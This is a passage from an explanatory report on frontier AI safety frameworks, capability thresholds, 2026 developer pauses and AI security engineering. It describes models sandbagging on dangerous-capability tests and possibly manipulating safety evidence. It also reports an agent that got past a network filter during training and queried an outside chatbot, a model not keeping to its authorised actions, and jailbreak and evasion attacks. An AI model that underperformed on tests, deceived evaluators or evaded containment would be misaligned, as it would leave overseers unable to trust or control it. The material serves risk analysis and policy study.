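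| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds unknown flaws and writes working attacks for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does better research than any human scientist, or cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

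The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it in a way that could cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist, so that the team could design, produce and spread the agent.

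Both companies' lower thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which two careful testers could apply differently. The thresholds describe the attacker more precisely. This helps in designing a test, because testers can infer little about a team of PhDs from a result for undergraduates.

The result also depends on the comparison point. OpenAI measures help in biology against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic compares its higher weapons threshold with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents a developer from justifying each model on the grounds that it adds little risk over the previous one. In the invented example, if five models in a row each raise the chance of success by 0.003 percentage points over the previous one, no single increase exceeds the limit of 0.005, but together they add 0.015 points, or 30 deaths a year.

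The Frontier Model Forum objects to fixed dates because a careful developer may fall behind competitors who release similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements in that situation, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the other company.

### Google DeepMind and the Chinese red lines

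Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first level for weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This is close to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm. The wording has the advantage of addressing harm directly, but to apply it, Google needs to estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success and the resulting deaths. Avoiding such estimates was a main reason for choosing capability thresholds.

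The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, beyond which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control the release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, beyond which the developer should suspend development or release. The scheme therefore includes a safety margin, but somebody still has to choose the tests and scores that separate yellow from red.

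### What it means to double the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because it can apply to the company's overall progress rather than to a single model. A model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The company could also meet it through "dramatic acceleration".

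That second route has four conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

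Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's example starts with a normal year in which a developer trains with three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

A company at twice the normal pace therefore improves 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold, because each year's gain multiplies the last. OpenAI's Critical level requires much faster progress. If the normal yearly rate in 2024 was also 9-fold, doing a generation's work in a fifth of the time would mean an improvement of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000-fold, in a year.

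Anthropic cautions that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress.

### Thresholds that models have crossed

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework requires a halt at this level, but only until the company has specified good enough safeguards and security controls.

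AISI later found that Astra could break through its hardest simulated network. This is consistent with the designation but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's wording refers to hardened real-world systems and AISI's network had no human defenders.

Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, between its two weapons thresholds. It therefore treats the model as a possible help to a science graduate with a known weapon, but not as a substitute for a world-class specialist in new ones. The gap between the two thresholds is wide, so later models could become considerably more dangerous without crossing another threshold.

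Anthropic's research threshold is a less clear-cut case. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares documents Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator before it sold shares to the public. On 2 November, the company warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

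A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true because this one concerns a single model, while the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

Counting expected acceleration makes sense for this danger because benchmark results show faster progress only after research has sped up, so a company that waited for them would be late with its safeguards. Anthropic admitted in the filings that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

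Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, because the company dropped its earlier commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Instead, it plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and more thorough tests for misalignment. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

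### Tests can miss what a model can do

Testers can show that a model has an ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-protected network, it has the ability to do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

OpenAI tries to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It uses the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. If it planned to publish the weights, it might also train the model further on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. Even so, it treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do.

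Capability is harder to measure when a model can recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term *sandbagging* for test responses that differ significantly from how a model performs in real conditions, which undermines the test. For example, a model might deliberately fail questions about weapons. Better prompting helps when a model underperforms unintentionally, but may do little when it is hiding its ability.

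OpenAI proposes either finding a way around the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true score. Suppose the alarm is at 55% and a model scores 45%. If testers think its true score could be up to 15 points higher, they should treat it as 60% and respond as if the alarm had gone off. But they would need some evidence for the 15 points, and the obvious source is a test that the model doesn't recognise as one.

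Anthropic expects the evidence for its risk assessments to become less trustworthy as models become more capable. By the time models reach its research threshold, they may be doing much of the work behind those assessments, and may also be good at deception. Test results would then be hardest to trust when the company most needs them. Anthropic sensibly recommends that developers at that stage examine whether AI systems could have manipulated key evidence.

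### Acting before the evidence is clear

Because tests leave so much doubt, developers sometimes apply safeguards without deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company called its stronger protections "precautionary and provisional" because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk.

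The calculation can favour precaution even when a model probably hasn't crossed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would add 40 deaths a year, and an 80% chance that it would add only 5:

(0.2 × 40) + (0.8 × 5) = 12 expected added deaths a year

That exceeds the tolerance of 10, even though the model is four times as likely to be under the limit as over it. A developer that waited until the model had probably crossed the limit would accept too much risk.

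Precaution is easiest when the safeguards already exist, because the main drawback may then be that the model refuses some harmless questions from biology students. It is much harder when the required response is to halt development, since a false alarm could waste months of work and a great deal of money. Developers are therefore more tempted to wait for proof when a threshold requires a more drastic response.

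### Who declares a crossing

The developer usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. It also bears the burden of a positive result, so it has a reason to interpret close cases in its own favour.

Anthropic's August risk report was one such case. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid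 slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The phrase "less than two" gave readers a more reassuring impression than the private figures supported. This doesn't prove that Anthropic crossed the threshold and concealed it. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

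Later measurements don't settle the matter either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The range was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of two. If that speedup carried over directly to Anthropic's 9-fold example, the improvement in a year would be 65-fold, with a range of 27-fold to about 470-fold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold looked as if it had "already been crossed".

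Outside review helped, but readers still can't check the conclusion. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to KSL, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That danger is real, and it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the threshold where secrecy is easiest to justify.

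Anthropic eventually declared that the threshold had been crossed, shortly before it sold shares to the public. This is some evidence that companies will sometimes report bad news. But a company preparing a share sale also has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Why a rough line may still be worth drawing

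The Frontier Model Forum defends thresholds as better than deciding case by case which safeguards a model needs. Without a threshold, a developer might make that decision when the model is finished, a launch date is set and a competitor is about to release something similar. Safeguards against biological or cyber attacks can take a long time to build, so a company that first considers them at launch may have to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release.

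It makes sense to set the threshold early, even when the number is a guess. If the danger starts at a test score of 60% and the developer has set the threshold at 70%, critics can see the mistake and press for a correction before a model gets there. They don't have that chance if managers first decide what is safe in the week of the launch.

The argument is weaker for thresholds that leave the difficult judgement until later. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say very specifically in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI chooses its indicative scores in advance, but its committee also weighs the evidence as a whole. This flexibility is reasonable when the tests are poor, but it allows the pressure to launch to regain some influence over the decision.

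## What do developers' safety frameworks promise, and have the promises held?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Most capability thresholds appear in these frameworks, next to the safeguards they trigger. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the British government urged companies to adopt similar policies, which it called "responsible capability scaling". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, and that four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

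Under the early policies, a developer was supposed to stop if its model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Stopping is the expensive part of these policies, and half of the twelve companies never fully committed to it.

### What the twelve policies share

METR looked for nine elements in the policies and found these:

| Element | Policies that have it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
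| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Some internal or outside oversight | 12 | none |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
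| Tests meant to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

METR found that only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had conditions for halting both release and development. It counted Anthropic based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

A policy can include an element without committing the company to much. xAI's policy, for example, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Some policies also omit elements because they have a different purpose. Cohere's deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, and a company worried mainly about those risks has less reason to set a threshold for pandemic weapons.

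### How the policies score against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tries to quantify what the twelve policies commit their companies to. It scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from the risk-management scheme of Campos and colleagues, and includes the quotations and reasoning behind the scores so that others can check them. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

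They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The governance gap is the most embarrassing for the companies because they could close it without any new science. Banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, with Anthropic far ahead at 75%. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit.

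Even the best policies are weak on risk analysis. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

It is reasonable to question whether the grading scheme is fair. Campos and Papadatos helped write both the scheme and the study that uses it to grade companies. Stelling and colleagues defend using it by arguing that the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries, but they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Companies also lose marks if they don't set numerical risk limits because they distrust them, even though Ziosi and colleagues have serious doubts about such numbers too.

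So I wouldn't read 34% as a failing grade. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because every point in it comes from a promise some company has already made. But all the scores measure only written commitments. A company could score well and ignore its own policy, or score poorly despite running careful tests that it never wrote down.

The wording of the commitments matters more now that California can penalize a large developer for breaking its published framework. Stelling and colleagues found that commitments about major decisions, including whether to pause, used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate," and they often couldn't tell who had the final say. It would be hard to prove in court that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" something.

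### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Most of Anthropic's changes to its safety policy have been partial revisions rather than full rewrites, and they show how promises change once a company has to keep them. The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for models that might help someone build a weapon. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

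On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced some tests of autonomy without amending the policy. Its testing sometimes left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. One set of tests wasn't designed to provide the sixfold margin in scale that the policy called for between a tested model and a dangerous one.

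Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That is plausible for the three days, but the missing techniques are more worrying, because leaving them out makes a model look weaker than it is.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, relaxed several rules that had caused trouble. Anthropic extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which had been a threshold for stricter safeguards, became a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. But the company added a threshold for AI research and kept its promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards.

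Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added thresholds but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is decent, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

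### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing the change, is fairly frank about what had gone wrong. The policy had led the company to build better filters against weapons questions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity" where it could no longer show that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either. Governments moved slowly. A single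 company may also be unable to provide some of the security that higher levels would need. RAND, an American research institute, judged that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's main argument is that developers face a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one stops while the others continue, the least careful determine the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence the others.

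A small invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a careful developer's models add 1 percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and those of two careless rivals add 3 points each:

everyone continues, nobody changes: 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 points

the careful developer stops: 3 + 3 = 6 points

the careful developer continues, and its research and example cut the rivals' risk by a fifth: 1 + (0.8 × 6) = 5.8 points

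Continuing is slightly better here. If the careful developer cuts its rivals' risk by only a tenth, the total is 6.4 points and stopping is better. The break-even point is a cut of one sixth. If competition from the careful developer makes its rivals hurry, the total could rise above 7.

Nobody has measured this effect, and the company estimating it has a financial interest in one of the answers. Rivals have copied Anthropic's policy and filters, which is evidence of its influence. But when Anthropic dropped the promise, it was preparing for a situation that it said in the July version had "not yet arisen".

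Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, were rather negative about the change at first and ended up more positive, but they raise substantial objections. A pause would have been a credible public signal that the company considered the danger serious. If the company instead reports that the risk is unacceptable while defending a release, the report won't attract the same attention. Many people had understood the old promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Other companies might copy the retreat without copying the new reporting. If Anthropic believes that only collective action will work, Williams and Freund think it should push harder for regulation.

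They nevertheless found the change better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind, or kept it and used an exception to avoid pausing. Instead, it admitted that it probably wouldn't pause alone. They already doubted that it would ever have paused. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so might have forced it to stop.

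An Anthropic employee made a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to the policy, although the company had always been free to revise it.

I find the case for candour persuasive, but it only justifies removing a promise that the company wouldn't have kept, and doesn't explain why so few new promises replaced it. Williams and Freund suggest some that would place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

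Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by state-level attackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund note that it gave no reason. Dropping cyberattacks looks worse now than it did in February, because the most serious incidents of the following summer involved AI agents attacking real computer systems. Version 3.4 still has no threshold for cyberattacks.

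### Promises that depend on rivals

The old promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader, requiring only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strict safeguards that the company could relax. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from weaker safeguards and promised to strengthen them if its competitors meet certain conditions.

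Anthropic now names three such situations. First, if it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their standard, delaying if necessary. Third, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

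The promises to delay will rarely apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei has said leading American developers are often only a few months apart. That makes it hard to be sure that no rival will "soon" catch up. Anthropic also can't have strong evidence about all its competitors if even one is secretive. The company admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

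OpenAI's equivalent clause, described in the previous section, allows the company to relax its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons with rivals could weaken standards across the industry.

Both sides of the dispute over marginal risk have a point. Suppose four companies each offer a model that would help the same group of attackers cause 40 deaths a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attackers use another and the deaths still happen, so each company can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero. But together the four models account for all 40 deaths, and a rule that bound all four companies could prevent them.

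A company that ignored marginal risk might therefore make sacrifices that help nobody, but if companies considered only marginal risk, all of them could justify continuing. Anthropic's compromise is to allow the marginal-risk argument but make it harder to use. If the company relies partly on this argument while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, what good it does by continuing, and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect directors, must both approve the report. I think this is a good rule, although outsiders have no vote.

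### What Risk Reports and roadmaps add

Anthropic replaced the pause promise with two kinds of document. One is a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In a Risk Report, unlike in the system cards that accompany new models, Anthropic must judge the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. The company must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

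The reports cover some models that the public can't use. Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from what the last report described. Models can change a lot between reports. If the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as recent estimates suggest, it grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic therefore also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one is significantly riskier.

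The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but doesn't consider binding. Anthropic has met some of them early. One was to build an automated system that found ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target, after comparing the system with bounty programmes that ran from April to September. The work is useful, and a public deadline probably helped it get staff, but Anthropic both chose the goal and decided that it had been met.

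Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model beyond the AI research threshold and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic must show them almost everything, and they may publish anything except confidential details.

METR's review of the misalignment argument in the August report fell short of that standard in one respect, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. But the policy didn't require a full review, since Anthropic had judged that no model in the report crossed the threshold.

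It is unclear whether an outside review will be required next time. The November threshold declaration that Zinner describes concerned expected models and Anthropic's general pace, while the review rule refers to a model that has crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid review could use that difference to argue that the rule doesn't apply. I hope Anthropic won't, since it says it is working towards making outside review a normal practice.

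Later revisions have tightened some commitments and loosened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it promised to disclose when it had removed material from the public version of a report, but it reduced the number of staff who must receive the full version, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Since the policy began, Anthropic has mostly loosened its commitments about when to stop and how much security to have, and mostly tightened those about what it discloses.

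### The contractor chats

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its filters against chemical and biological weapons questions regardless of what others do. The Next Web reported that 133 million contractor chats ran with the bioweapon filters off during the eleven-month lapse mentioned earlier.

It is unclear whether this broke the policy. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has allowed internal users and sufficiently trusted outsiders to work without the filters if it controls their access and monitors them. Contractors could fall under that exception. But the exception only protects anyone if the company has decided to use it and set up the monitoring, and the eleven-month gap suggests that nobody had been checking.

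The number of chats is a poor measure of harm, since contractors presumably had ordinary work to do. If one chat in 10 million had come from someone seeking help with a weapon, there would have been about 13 such chats, which is a large number for this kind of misuse, though it would be small for most others.

Anthropic disclosed the lapse, and its reporting rules are supposed to encourage such disclosures. The case also shows a limit of scoring policies by their text, since a framework can clearly name the right safeguard while that safeguard is switched off.

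In an exchange summarised by thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including the dropped pause promise and a compliance framework that in his view contains nothing binding on internal use of models. Amodei responded by citing sacrifices the company had made as evidence of its seriousness, including its biological filtering, its support for SB 53 and a delay to its Mythos model. Those sacrifices were real, but they don't bind the company to make similar ones in future.

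### Who actually paused

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, and neither did so simply because a model had reached a written threshold.

On 18 August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In September it paused again, until 1 October, and also halted other training, tests and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the decision to an agent that had got past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot.

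OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. By 1 December, AISI had results for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

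OpenAI's framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards, and Astra was approaching that level in cybersecurity during August. The September pause is harder to attribute to the framework, because it followed a failure to contain an agent, and how an agent behaves during training is a separate question from how capable it is. Pausing was sensible, but the framework's thresholds didn't clearly cover the case.

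Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, but it still delayed its next model. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would begin the main training run in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur, he said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, and it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different commitments, and Mathur's account is more specific.

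The delay tests the collective-action argument, because Anthropic had warned that stopping alone might make the world less safe and then slowed down alone. The two positions are compatible if the delay is short. Amodei put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks uses up about 12% to 23% of it, while a year would use up all of it. The argument is therefore a much stronger reason to refuse a long pause than a short one, and most of the pauses that safety work has needed so far have lasted weeks.

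These decisions are encouraging, but outsiders can infer little from them about what a company would do next time. OpenAI stopped after public embarrassments, and Anthropic by then had enough money and attention to make such a gesture. A written promise to pause would matter most when the evidence was ambiguous, a rival was close behind and nobody outside the company knew there was a problem. None of the 2026 pauses happened under all of those conditions.

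### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. That is a large sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and it is better evidence of intent than more written policy would be.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by the start of December, but it has described some practices that may go into it. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. It has not yet said what result would require it to stop.

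Meanwhile, OpenAI has kept using the old levels. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The framework permits such a release if the safeguards are good enough, and the main safeguard here is limiting who can use the model.

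There is also some doubt about who will apply the new rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. The rewritten framework could remove the doubt by naming the people who run the assessments and giving them the power to delay a launch.

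## What does AI security engineering do?

AI security engineers routinely limit who can use a model, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber, and work to stop people from getting around the limit. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes the problem in terms of a valuable asset, an adversary and a vulnerability.

An adversary changes which protections work. Lin and colleagues use the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. This doesn't help against someone who alters the message on purpose, because they can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

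### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system. Imagine a bank that uses a model to score card payments for fraud.

*Confidentiality* means people without permission can't get restricted information, such as customers' payment records or the model's weights. *Integrity* means the system does its intended job and nobody has tampered with it or its data. A thief who disguises a payment to get it past the detector violates integrity, even without breaking into the bank's computers. *Availability* means legitimate users can get the service when they need it. An attacker could send the detector inputs that take unusually long to process, leaving customers waiting at the till.

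The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". For generative AI, it adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, as jailbreaks do. The extra category is useful because this attacker may be a paying customer who steals nothing and leaves the system working normally for everyone else.

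### The working cycle

A security team first lists its assets. The European standards body ETSI requires this in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), including how the assets connect. The bank's list would include the model's weights, the records of past payments, the labels marking which were fraudulent, and the software that links the model to the card network.

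The team then states who might attack and what access they would have. A thief with a stolen card can only submit payments and see which ones go through, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. A clerk who labels disputed payments can alter the training data, and a software supplier may be able to change the code.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model, from everything in a *white-box* attack to almost nothing in a *black-box* attack. Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, which a gang with a few hundred stolen cards could manage.

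Once the attackers are defined, the team looks for weaknesses each of them could use and ranks them. Suppose a gang has a 50% chance this year of finding a loophole that would cost the bank €60,000, while a dishonest clerk has a 2% chance of causing €500,000 in damage. The expected losses are €30,000 and €10,000, so the team would probably fix the loophole first, unless the clerk's access is much cheaper to fix. ETSI lets the company running the system weigh the cost of each protection against its own risk tolerance.

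Protections often limit what an attacker can try. ETSI requires developers who give outsiders access to a model to protect it against attacks made through that access, for example by limiting how fast anyone can send queries. The bank could lock a card after three refusals, so an attacker would need more than 300 cards to make 1,000 refused attempts. ETSI also requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its job.

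The team then tests again, because new defences for AI have often failed. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and another group later defeated 13 proposed defences. Testing a defence only against well-known attacks can make it look stronger than it is, so good testers design a new attack for it, as a determined criminal would.

Finally, the team prepares for attacks that succeed. ETSI requires an incident management plan and a recovery plan. It marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". A company must log what its system and users do, but it only "should" analyse those logs for signs of a breach, so it could comply without anybody reading them.

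### The main classes of attack

In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which small changes would most increase its error. Researchers have used this method to design printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make models misread road signs.

Real attackers often use cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to deceive the detector, using simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. The identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A defence that stops only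 mathematically optimised attacks may therefore miss much of the fraud.

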